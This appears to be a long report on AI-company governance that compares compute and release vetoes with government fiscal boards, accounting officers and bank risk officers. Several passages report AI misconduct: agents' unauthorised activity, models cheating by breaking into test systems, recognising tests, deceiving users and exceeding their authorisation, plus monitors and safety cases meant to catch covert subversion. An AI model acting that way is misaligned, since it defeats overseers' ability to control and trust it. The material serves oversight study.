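American governments have sometimes given outside boards direct power over a budget. When New York City could no longer borrow in 1975, the state created an Emergency Financial Control Board. The governor, the state comptroller and three people the governor chose held five of its seven votes, and the mayor and city comptroller held the other two. The board could reject the city's financial plan and its major contracts, including union contracts. It also controlled the account that received the city's revenue, so the city couldn't simply ignore a refusal.

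Congress created a five-member board for Washington, D.C., in 1995, and the president appointed its members after consulting congressional leaders. The board could impose its own budget if the city's was unacceptable, which gave it more power than a veto would. It soon expanded beyond finance, taking over the public schools in 1996, and the next year Congress moved control of nine city agencies from the mayor to the board.

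A 2016 law, PROMESA, created Puerto Rico's board. The president appoints its seven voting members, mostly from lists that congressional leaders supply, while the island's governor has a seat but no vote. The board can write a fiscal plan or budget itself if the elected government's version doesn't meet its requirements.

New York balanced its budget by 1981, and the board's main powers lapsed in 1986. Washington's board suspended its work in 2001 after four balanced budgets in a row. In Puerto Rico, the board led a court process that sharply reduced the government's debt. The boards' contribution is hard to judge because New York also received federal loans and loan guarantees, Washington benefited from the economic boom of the late 1990s, and Puerto Rico had special bankruptcy powers.

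Critics object that such boards displace elected governments. The objection is particularly serious in Puerto Rico, whose residents can't vote for president and have no voting member of Congress. It applies less to an AI developer, because nobody elected its executives. But an outside board that could write the compute budget would take decisions away from the directors, who are legally responsible for the company. It could also expand its role, as Washington's board did, until it was running the projects it was supposed to check.

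The rules for ending the boards' powers may be the most useful part for a company. The New York and Washington boards' powers lapsed after each city met financial conditions written in law, not at the mayor's discretion. A developer could likewise require that it pass outside audits for several years before its executives may propose weakening a veto.

PROMESA, the law that created Puerto Rico's financial oversight board, lets the president remove board members only for cause, yet President Trump dismissed most of them in August 2025. A company's rule against removing a veto holder is similarly weak unless that person can get a quick ruling from a court or arbitrator.

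### The White House accord and state laws

Governments have so far asked AI developers' boards for oversight more than for vetoes. In September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company could break it without a penalty.

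California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, including the internal governance practices they use to carry it out. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the law doesn't require a board committee with the power to refuse a release, and it sets no rule for dividing compute. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect in January 2027.

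Because the company writes the framework, it can limit what the state can enforce. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI did this with its Frontier Governance Framework, which is meant to satisfy SB 53. The older Preparedness Framework covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the newer one largely covers models it deploys externally.

OpenAI's memorandum with California is stronger in this respect, because it names the committee and specifies its power to halt a release. But only the attorney general and OpenAI are parties to it. If the company ignored the committee's decision to halt a release and the attorney general chose not to sue, a committee member could not sue on the basis of the memorandum alone.

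## Officers who can refuse, and overrides on the record

A board committee can judge a release that executives have planned for months, but it may not meet in time to judge a transfer of chips that an executive wants by Friday. An officer who works at the company every day can read the list of jobs, ask engineers what an experiment is for, and refuse the transfer before it happens. An officer with a technical background can also tell whether the flagship project needs 4,000 more chips or its leaders want a comfortable margin, which few outside directors could do.

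The officer usually works for the chief executive whose proposals they check, which weakens the post. The chief executive may be able to fire the officer, set their pay and approve their staff. An officer who refuses a transfer may soon need the chief executive's support for a larger budget.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer holds this post. The officer carries out the safety framework, reviews major contracts for consistency with it, and receives reports of possible violations. The officer also interprets the framework and helps propose changes to it.

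The officer's most important power, shared with the chief executive, is to approve risk reports and the plans that follow from them. Under the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic's experts draft each report and collect criticism of it from colleagues, and then both officials must approve it. The officer therefore seems to have a veto. But the policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two, and it does not specify who appoints or removes the officer, so a chief executive might replace an officer who refused with one who would agree.

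The policy also sets no route for taking such a dispute to the board. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision, the report and the internal criticism promptly after the two officials give their approval. They need to consent only in the special case of a marginal risk analysis. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic promised to share deployment decisions with both bodies "before moving forward". Under the current wording, they could learn of an objection after the model is in use.

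Staff can report a suspected violation anonymously, either to the officer or to an executive who doesn't report to the officer. The company updates the board on these reports every quarter, and promptly if it substantiates one that involves a material safety risk. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. The policy has no similar rule for reports about the chief executive. Overruling the officer on a matter of judgement might not count as a violation anyway.

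The trust offers another route. Since April 2026 it has had the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026). The company must also brief the trustees regularly, and an officer who attends a briefing could tell them about a dispute. The outside reviewers have 30 days to comment, which is too slow for a six-week transfer of chips but might be fast enough for a large training run.

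Much depends on who holds the post. AI Productivity reported that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took it over from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, when the company revised its policy in 2024. Kaplan is also one of the seven founders who share control of the Class F votes, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A chief executive would find it hard to bully a co-founder with a vote. But Kaplan is not independent, because his wealth depends on the company's success and he presumably has research of his own that needs chips.

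In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi counted the requirement for these approvals among the commitments that seemed to matter most. He still thought the policy rests mainly on trust, because Anthropic can change it at any time. The board would have to consent, but nothing stops the directors and the two officials from agreeing to weaken it.

### Safety staff at OpenAI

OpenAI's safety and security teams used to report directly to Altman. The Information reported that he told staff in 2026 he had given up this oversight to focus on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres.

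The change could help the teams, because Altman was spending his time on financing and construction, and a manager with more time for safety might notice problems sooner. It could also harm them, because a head of safety who no longer reports to the chief executive needs another person's support to get a complaint about chips to him. If that person also runs research, they will have to choose between the safety team's request and their own projects.

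An evaluator should ask for the name of each person in the reporting line and who sets that person's pay. The evaluator should also check whether the head of safety can speak to the board's Safety and Security Committee without a manager present. OpenAI's leadership has the final say on safeguards, so the committee may be the only place where a head of safety can appeal.

### British accounting officers

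Each British government department has an accounting officer who can object to a minister's spending but cannot block it. The Treasury appoints this officer, normally the permanent secretary, who is the department's top civil servant. The accounting officer answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends its money. Ministers decide policy, so a minister and the accounting officer often have to settle whether a proposal is a proper use of public funds.

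The accounting officer tests the proposal against four standards in the Treasury's rulebook, *Managing Public Money*:

| Standard | Question for the official |
|---|---|
| Regularity | Do the law, Parliament's approval and the Treasury's rules allow the spending? |
| Propriety | Does it meet the standards of conduct that Parliament expects? |
| Value for money | Is it better for the public purse as a whole than the alternatives, including doing nothing? |
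| Feasibility | Can the department carry it out properly and on time? |

If the proposal fails, the official explains why and tries to find a version that would pass. A minister who still wants the original must give the official a written direction to proceed. The official must then carry it out, but the minister takes responsibility for the decision. The official sends the papers to the Treasury and to the head of the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament. The auditor normally passes them to the Public Accounts Committee, where members of Parliament question officials about waste. The department also publishes the exchange unless it has good reason to keep it confidential.

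Suppose the hypothetical developer gave a safety officer the same role, and its rules reserved at least 2,500 chips for safety every week. Moving 4,000 of safety's 5,000 chips to the flagship project would leave only 1,000, so it would fail the test of regularity. The officer would refuse to approve the move without a written direction, which the chief executive would have to sign in their own name, with their reasons. The officer would not have a veto, because the chief executive could still move the chips by signing the direction.

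### What happened after ministers gave directions

The Institute for Government, a British think tank, keeps a list of directions going back to 1990. Ministers gave fewer than ten in most years and hardly any under the coalition government of 2010 to 2015. They gave close to twenty in 2020, mostly for schemes to help people and businesses through the pandemic. Officials had little time to collect evidence on value for money and asked for directions even on measures they may have thought sensible, so the increase doesn't mean that ministers became reckless.

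The best-known direction of the past decade or so concerned Kids Company, a charity for vulnerable children in London. It had received more than £40 million from central government and was again running out of money in June 2015. Richard Heaton, the permanent secretary of the Cabinet Office, advised that a further grant of £3 million would not be value for money. Two ministers, Oliver Letwin and Matthew Hancock, directed him to pay it in return for the charity reorganising. The charity received the money on 30 July and closed on 5 August.

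Kids Company's collapse is weaker evidence that Heaton was right than it first appears. On the day of the payment, the press reported allegations of sexual assault at the charity, and donors withdrew. The police later found no grounds for charges, and in 2021 a High Court judge found that the charity would probably have survived without the allegations. Heaton's objection has to be judged on what he knew in June, and the published letters make that possible.

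The National Audit Office also found that officials had worried about Kids Company since 2002 and that ministers kept funding it. Nobody asked for a ministerial direction until 2015, when the government had already spent many times the amount in dispute.

| Year | Proposal | Main objection | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | £234 million in aid for the Pergau dam in Malaysia | Value for money | High Court ruled the aid unlawful in 1994 |
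| 2015 | £3 million for Kids Company | Value for money | Charity closed within a week |
| 2018 | Starting new technical courses, called T levels, in 2020 | Feasibility | First three courses started on time |
| 2022 | Sending asylum seekers to Rwanda | Value for money | New government cancelled the scheme in 2024 after four people had gone voluntarily |

The T levels case shows that an official can be too cautious, at least about the start date. An override on the record lets the superior openly take a risk the official objects to, whereas a veto would prevent it.

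### Whether directions deter bad spending

A list of directions can't show how many bad proposals the prospect of a direction prevented. If a minister drops a plan on hearing that the permanent secretary will ask for a direction, nothing appears on the list. A year with no directions might mean that ministers behaved well, that they feared publicity or that officials kept quiet.

There is some evidence that officials kept quiet. In 2016 the National Audit Office concluded that accounting officers had much weaker incentives to protect value for money than to satisfy their ministers. Permanent secretaries are harder to dismiss than most company executives, but it can be done. In September 2022 a new government removed the Treasury's permanent secretary, Tom Scholar, within days of taking office. He had not refused a payment, but his colleagues would have noticed how quickly a minister could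 remove one of them.

Publicity also fails to deter a minister who doesn't expect to be embarrassed by it. Pandemic support was popular, and the government was proud of the Rwanda scheme. Similarly, a chief executive who tells the industry that speed is essential may be happy to sign an order taking chips from safety research.

The record is more reliably useful after the decision. Tim Lankester, the official in charge of overseas aid, had objected that the Pergau project was a bad buy, and campaigners who challenged the aid in court could rely on his objection. At an AI developer, a similar document would let directors compare the chief executive's reasons with what happened and count how often overrides benefited the same project. The directors would also need the power to act on what they found, as the court had.

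Directions therefore suit reversible decisions. If the board disagrees with a transfer of chips, it can send them back, though safety research will have lost some time. The board can't recall a model that users have already downloaded, so an officer's refusal to release one should hold until a body other than the proposer has overruled it.

### The European Commission's financial controller

The central financial controller of the European Commission, the European Union's executive body, once had much stronger powers than a British accounting officer has. Under financial rules adopted in 1977, departments needed the controller's approval before each commitment of money and each payment. The Commission could overrule a refusal unless the budget had no money for the expense, but it had to give full reasons and inform the European Court of Auditors.

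In 1999 a committee of independent experts investigated fraud, mismanagement and favouritism at the European Commission. Its first report, in March, led the entire Commission under Jacques Santer to resign. Its second, in September, examined financial controls and recommended abolishing central approval of spending. The experts found that this approval moved responsibility from the manager who spent the money to the controller who approved it, and in practice left neither responsible. The manager could cite the controller's approval, and the controller, who saw only the file, could say that the manager knew the project.

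The hypothetical company could easily repeat this mistake with compute. If a safety officer had to approve every job, project leads would learn which wording got requests approved and stop asking themselves whether the requests were justified. Anthropic's joint approval covers only occasional risk reports, but two people still sign for each decision, and each may later say they relied on the other.

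The Commission replaced central approval with financial rules that took effect in 2003. Department heads became responsible for both spending and the checks on it, and each had to sign a yearly declaration about how their department had used its money. A second staff member, not subordinate to the person who started a transaction, had to check it before payment. A new internal audit service examined whether these checks worked.

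The new rules also included a procedure similar to a British direction. An official who thought an instruction to spend was irregular had to object in writing. If the superior confirmed the instruction in writing with reasons, the official was no longer liable for it.

The European Court of Auditors continued to find too many errors in EU payments for many years after the reform. National governments manage most of that money, however, so the error rates are weak evidence either way on whether the Commission's own managers became more responsible. The experts' argument about responsibility is still convincing.

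### Risk officers in American banks

Banks provide better statistical evidence about officers whose job is to restrain their colleagues. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) covers more than 70 large American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from 1995 to 2010. Many had a chief risk officer, who limits how much the bank can lose on loans and trades.

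One index measured how much standing banks' risk officers and risk committees had. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid executives and earned more relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and had an independent director with banking experience.

The measure of risk was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares during the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with a higher score before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better profits and share returns during it. Over the whole period, banks with a higher score in one year also tended to have lower tail risk and a higher return on assets the next year.

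The result doesn't prove that powerful risk officers made the banks safer. A cautious board might hire a strong risk officer and also avoid risky loans for its own reasons. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes lasting differences in caution, but a bank that became more cautious could have given its risk officer more power and cut risky loans at the same time. The data also don't show whether any officer refused a trade. Pay is only a sign of influence, and a well-paid officer may have more to lose by annoying the chief executive.

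An evaluator could still draw on the index to assess an AI developer, by comparing the safety officer's pay with that of the heads of research and checking whether the officer attends the meetings where executives divide compute. High pay should count for less if most of it is in company shares, because the officer could lower the shares' value by delaying a release.

### "Who Can Say No?"

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), released this month, aims to make such officers' powers visible. It defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time to change the outcome. It proposes that AI developers publish who inside the company can stop a training run or deployment, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when development becomes too fast to check.

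To answer satisfactorily, the company would have to name a person, give the date the arrangement took effect and include a number that someone else can measure. It would also have to show that someone had used or tested the power to stop, or admit that nobody had. A statement such as "our leadership takes safety seriously" provides none of this information.

Each important decision would have a named owner and a record that staff complete before anyone acts on the decision. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, whether the company could still undo it and what happened afterwards. If the owner went ahead despite a warning, their name would be public. Challengers' names would stay confidential so that junior staff could object without risking their careers.

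This would address the problem the experts found at the European Commission, because the company could not later claim that a process had made the decision. Naming someone can also make them too cautious. The paper gives the example of surgeons who kept their death rates down by refusing very sick patients. A later review should therefore check whether the owner disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings, not just whether the decision turned out well.

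The second measure is a supervisor inside the company with an employee's access and the power to stop certain actions, such as a training run above a set size or the use of autonomous AI agents outside a test environment. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive, and all participating developers would pay into a fund for the supervisors' salaries. A concern would go first to a senior person at the company, then to the board and finally to an independent body that doesn't exist yet, with a time limit at each step.

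The paper contrasts this with the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. Those evaluators could inspect and warn, but neither company has explained who outside it could stop anything. The paper accepts that a supervisor may also fail. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and worried about the bank for years, but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

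The third measure is to publish how long each generation of models takes to build and how long an independent team takes to check it. Suppose the hypothetical company builds each new model in 60 days and reviewers need 75 days. If the company starts its third model on the day it finishes the second, it will have built the third 15 days before the review of the second is complete. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such unfinished checks "review debt". They don't treat the two times as a measure of safety, since the length of a review doesn't show how good it is. They want each developer to announce in advance which checks it must complete before its next step.

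OpenAI engineers saw some of the unauthorised activity by the company's AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. That delay matters because a supervisor with the power to stop the agents would have needed to understand the warning signs first.

The paper's evidence is mainly a comparison with fifty older safeguards, from Roman tribunes to football referees, almost all of which it argues began as a single rule. But the authors chose the list, and the safeguards people still remember are likely to be the ones that survived. Many single rules have surely disappeared without leading to anything. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they might gain from its adoption. For now, the authors ask developers only to publish their arrangements. The supervisor's power to stop would come from a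 later contract or law.

### An override record for the invented developer

The hypothetical developer could combine the British direction with a short wait that lets the board step in. Its safety officer runs no research project. When the officer refuses a transfer of compute, the chief executive can override the refusal only by signing a one-page record. The transfer cannot take effect until four days after the board's safety committee receives that record.

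For the six-week transfer of 4,000 chips, the record could look like this.

| Entry | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Decision | Move 4,000 of safety's 5,000 chips to the flagship project from 1 March to 12 April |
| Proposed by | The chief executive, who sponsors the flagship project |
| Refused by | The safety officer, on 23 February |
| Reason for refusal | Safety would have 1,000 chips, and company rules guarantee it 2,500 in any week |
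| Expected loss | Tests for deceptive behaviour in the flagship model would finish after its planned launch |
| Alternatives | Take the chips from customer service, which would lose 8% of its capacity, or finish the flagship's work about six days later |
| Reason for override | The chief executive's own explanation, including why each alternative is worse |
| Possible to undo? | The company can return the chips within a day, but can't recover tests missed before launch |
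| Limits | The transfer ends on 12 April, and the flagship lends safety 4,000 chips of the same quality for the next six weeks |
| Sent to | The board's safety committee, on 25 February; it can cancel the override before 1 March |
| Signed by | The chief executive and, to confirm that the objection is accurate, the safety officer |
| Later review | In July the committee compares the expected loss and gain with what happened |

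The entry for alternatives may be the most useful, because a director who knows nothing about chips can use it to judge whether the proposal is worthwhile. With 34,000 chips instead of 30,000, the flagship project would take six weeks instead of 6.8, so the chief executive is proposing to stop most safety research to save just under six days.

The officer should write the refusal and the expected loss, because the chief executive's staff would be tempted to soften them. If the chief executive won't sign, the transfer doesn't happen. The company should keep the original and every later change where neither the officer nor the chief executive can delete them, and publish a summary that omits trade secrets and the names of researchers who objected.

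Only the committee should be able to override a refusal of a large training run or a release, because those decisions are much harder to undo. The chief executive would request the override on the same page, and a committee member would sign it.

The committee should also receive a count of the proposals that executives changed after the officer challenged them. If an officer persuades the flagship team to borrow 1,000 chips instead of 4,000, the register shows no override, even though that officer has done more for safety research than one who loses a well-documented argument. If the register contains neither overrides nor changed proposals, the committee should ask the officer in private whether anyone has discouraged them from refusing.

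Finally, the chief executive should need the committee's consent to dismiss the officer, cut their pay or move them to another job. Otherwise the easiest way to avoid signing an override would be to replace the officer with someone who never refuses.

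## Reviewing a training run or release before consenting

An override record is of little use to a committee that can't tell whether the officer's objection was right. Its members usually have to judge evidence from the project's own staff a few days before the chief executive wants to start the training run or release the model.

In November 2026 OpenAI said that its staff review a model by considering whether its combined protections are enough for what it can do and what it can access. During training, when staff know least about how the model will behave, they rely mostly on isolating and monitoring it. Once employees or customers use the model, more depends on whether it does what people intend. The release of Astra two months earlier shows what evidence reviewers have to weigh.

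### What the tests can establish

OpenAI had suspected since 7 August that Astra might be able to attack well-protected computer systems without human help, which would put it at the "Critical" level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

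Other tests examined what Astra would try to do. Staff gave models very hard or impossible tasks and left them a way to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to break in during 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, while Sol refused 59%.

A committee member doesn't need to be an engineer to question these figures. A refusal rate of 91.5% means that the model itself let through about one request in twelve, so the member should ask how many of those the other safeguards stopped. The perfect result on cheating is weaker evidence if Astra recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic lists this problem among the limitations of its August risk report, warning that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

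### Safety cases

A safety case is meant to supply the argument needed to get from test results to a judgement. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as an argument about deploying a system in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that developers could also use one to justify developing a model.

An assessment that Apollo Research agreed to carry out at OpenAI shows what the structure adds. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims it will check:

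- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends on the fourth. If monitors can't detect such reasoning, the absence of known attempts proves little, because staff might have missed them. OpenAI now tests how easily monitors can follow a model's reasoning, since a model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. A committee that saw only a list of scores could easily overlook how much the argument depends on this one test.

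OpenAI's September guidelines describe some of the evidence a safety case for training should contain. Developers would keep tamper-proof records of their AI agents' actions, and a monitoring system would automatically pause a run when it raised a priority alert. Developers would also track whether models recognise tests, and set limits beyond which a run could not continue. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. They don't cover internal use or release, so a committee can't treat a good safety case for training as one for launch. A model that was safe without internet access may be unsafe once it has access to employees' files.

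Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006, a year after engineers completed a safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, one of the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had left many hazards unresolved. An AI developer's staff could easily make the same assumption about a model that resembles the last one. The committee should ask for a list of unresolved hazards and the name of the most qualified person who disagrees with the conclusion.

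### What "may be reviewed" leaves optional

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the evidence goes to the company's Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend approving a deployment, testing further or adding protections. Management then decides. In *Path to Astra*, the company wrote "we believe" the safeguards were sufficient, but it didn't name who made the decision or mention what the advisory group had recommended.

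The November account is looser, because "may be reviewed" leaves open which decisions the advisory group and the board's Safety and Security Committee review, and who chooses those decisions. It also doesn't specify whether they review a decision before it takes effect, or whether an objection delays the model.

Suppose the invented company finishes testing its flagship model on a Monday, the chief executive approves it on Wednesday and customers get it on Friday. Under OpenAI's wording, the chief executive could tell the committee on Friday evening, or not at all, and still have followed the procedure. Either way, customers would have the model before the committee had a chance to use its power to halt the release.

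OpenAI might have written "may" for a harmless reason, since a large developer moves too many experimental models between stages for a part-time committee to examine. OpenAI's agreement with California also gives the committee an approval right on safety and security, which a blog post can't take away. And the company has introduced an alignment evaluation that, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, can block a model before employees use it. This check doesn't depend on anyone calling a meeting, but someone still has to choose the pass mark, and the committee should know who can change it.

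A company could replace "may" with a short list of decisions, such as the first release of a new model, that must go to the committee before they take effect. The committee would receive a weekly list of all other decisions and could call in any of them for review. It should also get the advisory group's recommendation in the group's own words, at the same time as management does.

In 2024 the committee reviewed both the criteria and the test results for OpenAI's o1 model, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*. Reviewing the criteria matters because a model that would have failed a test can pass if executives lower the standard. The committee should therefore approve the standard before anyone knows the results.

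### Conditions and launch

The committee can also attach conditions to its consent. When OpenAI released Astra, it at first let only a small group of testers use the model's most advanced cyber abilities. It also added a monitor that stops a task when the model seems to be doing something unauthorised. The company expected these safeguards to interrupt some of its customers' legitimate work.

The committee has to state who may lift each condition on its consent. If executives can open the full cyber tools to all customers a week after launch, the committee has in effect consented to a release it never reviewed.

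For a training run, the most useful condition may be a rule for stopping. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The default is therefore to stop, so a project's sponsor can't keep the run going by prolonging the discussion. In November, IT Home, a Chinese technology site, reported that OpenAI had since built a "Control Room" that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Most of the delay will therefore come from deciding whether to give the order.

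### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained why a body with the right to refuse may still decide very little. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), they distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior with formal authority who knows too little to judge the options will usually accept whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes, which gives the subordinate real authority.

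In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among several projects, some of which would be terrible for both. Someone who knows nothing about the projects would therefore rather do nothing than pick one at random. The superior learns what every project is worth with probability *E* and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate learns the same with probability *e*. Each can raise their own probability by working harder, but dislikes doing so.

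An informed superior picks the project they like best. An uninformed superior approves the choice of an informed subordinate, because their interests overlap enough to make that choice better than no project. The subordinate's choice therefore prevails when only the subordinate is informed, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

Suppose a board has a 0.2 probability of learning enough to judge a decision, and the chief executive has a 0.9 probability. The executive's choice prevails when the executive learns enough and the board does not, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If better information raises the board's probability to 0.6, the executive's choice prevails with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the executive's real authority halves without any change in the board's formal powers.

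Aghion and Tirole also found that subordinates put less effort into looking for good projects when their superiors often overrule them, because they gain less from finding one. If the burden of that effort rises with the square of *e*, the executive's best choice of *e* is proportional to 1 − *E*. In the example, it would fall from 0.9 to 0.45.

| | Board makes an informed choice | Executive's choice prevails | Nobody knows enough to act |
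|---|---|---|---|
| Board knows little | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Board knows more, executive's effort unchanged | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Board knows more, executive makes less effort | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Whether the board gains depends on how far the board and the executive disagree. Suppose the board's favourite project is worth 1 to it and the executive's favourite is worth 0.5. The board's expected result rises from 0.56 in the first row to 0.69 in the third, not counting the effort it spends. If the executive's favourite is worth 0.9 to the board, the result falls from 0.85 to 0.76. In this example, closer supervision benefits the board only if the executive's favourite is worth less than about 0.74 to it.

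A committee therefore has the most reason to inform itself about decisions where the executive's interests differ most from its own, such as whether to shorten testing of a model the executive sponsors. It could leave routine technical choices to the staff. Close supervision might also make safety staff less thorough if they expect the committee's own experts to repeat their tests.

The model gives the board more power than most companies' rules do, because it lets an informed superior choose any project, not just veto one. It also assumes that the two sides learn independently. Real committees mostly read papers that executives have approved, so an executive can lower *E* by leaving out an awkward test result.

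### The GPT-4 test in India

In late 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on some users in India, several months before OpenAI released the model. The two companies had a joint safety board to approve such uses, but Microsoft went ahead without its approval. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), reports that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it during the meeting.

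Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It later told The New York Times that the tests had included an early version of the model and that the joint board had approved them only afterwards.

The joint board had formal authority over the test but no real authority, because it had no evidence to review and didn't know there was a decision to make. Nobody has shown that the test harmed users. The main damage was to the approval process, since staff at both companies could see that a team could skip it and get approval later.

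Hagey also reports that Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that the joint board had approved only one. Any director can easily do the same by asking for the signed approval instead of accepting a claim that it exists.

### Nine days for GPT-4o

OpenAI gave its staff only nine days to test GPT-4o's safety before launching it in May 2024, according to unnamed sources cited in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024). Murati often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team. The Washington Post reported that the company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

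Under the rules at the time, OpenAI's leadership decided on releases, and the board could reverse those decisions. Nobody has reported that the board tried to, and the Safety and Security Committee was formed about two weeks after the launch.

Nine days may be enough to test a model that differs little from its predecessor, so the review wasn't necessarily inadequate. The order of events is more worrying, because once a company has fixed the launch date and planned the party, test results have to be very bad before anyone will call off the launch. A committee could ask for the test plan before executives set a date, and for a list of every test that staff shortened or dropped afterwards.

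### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model was less prone than earlier ones to give up on difficult tasks, but Jain described a trade-off in which a model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is also more likely to exceed its instructions.

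The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing.

OpenAI lost a planned release, but the loss was limited because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month and the company hopes to train future models from the same base model. Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, saying the withheld model would not have been good for users. If he is right, executives had both commercial and safety reasons to withhold it, so the case doesn't show what they would do with a dangerous model that was also an excellent product.

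Neither account mentions a role for the board committee, so the case provides no evidence that the committee's veto works. The findings of OpenAI's safety staff did change the outcome, which is good evidence that the staff had real authority over this release.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped important training twice that year. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It had evidence from the break-in at Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level. Help Net Security reported that the new security measures caused significant costs and delays to the company's research. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, when OpenAI restarted it under new safety and security requirements. The company still held back some smaller experimental runs.

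On 20 September a model in training got limited internet access through a badly configured address system. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT Home. The company later cited the pause as a safety choice that had hurt it competitively, and said it had paused without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

Anthropic delayed its next large model and lost some of its lead over competitors as a result. The Greek site Infocom, citing TechCrunch, reports that the company made the decision independently of any safety incidents.

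All three decisions appear to have come from management. No board veto appears in any of the accounts, and the only known formal requests for delay from OpenAI's committee are the two Kolter described in court, where he did not name the models. Directors may have pressed for the pauses in private, but an evaluator shouldn't credit them without minutes or some other record.

OpenAI's pauses also came after alarming events, when executives had public and practical reasons to stop. A veto matters more when the warning signs are weak, a competitor is ahead and nobody outside the company knows there is a problem. Anthropic's delay may be closer to that situation, although its chief executive had been calling publicly for slower development, and rushing the next model would have made him look inconsistent.

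### Outside review at the trust's request

Most of the evidence comes from management, so a board that wants to raise *E* needs other sources. Anthropic's trust, for example, can request an outside review of a risk report. The reviewers receive a version with almost nothing removed and assess its reasoning, whether it gives enough information, and the redactions in the public version. They can publish their disagreements as long as they don't reveal confidential information. Anthropic excludes organisations with a financial interest in the company, and reviewers whose success depends entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies.

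The outside reviews are independent, but they come late. Reviewers may get a report up to a week after the board and the trust do, and they then have 30 days to comment, so their findings may reach the board 37 days after the report does. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the trust review a report, but doesn't yet require it. A model released between reports could also be in use for months before the reviewers comment on it.

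If nobody asks for a review, Anthropic's policy requires one only when a report both covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that an outside researcher would consider important. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the first condition a very high bar. Anthropic has gone further than its policy requires, working with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on several reviews over the past year. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises one METR response as questioning the company's methods while agreeing that the risk was low. A board should want to hear both points, because a weak method that gave the right answer for one model may not for the next.

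### Embedded evaluators

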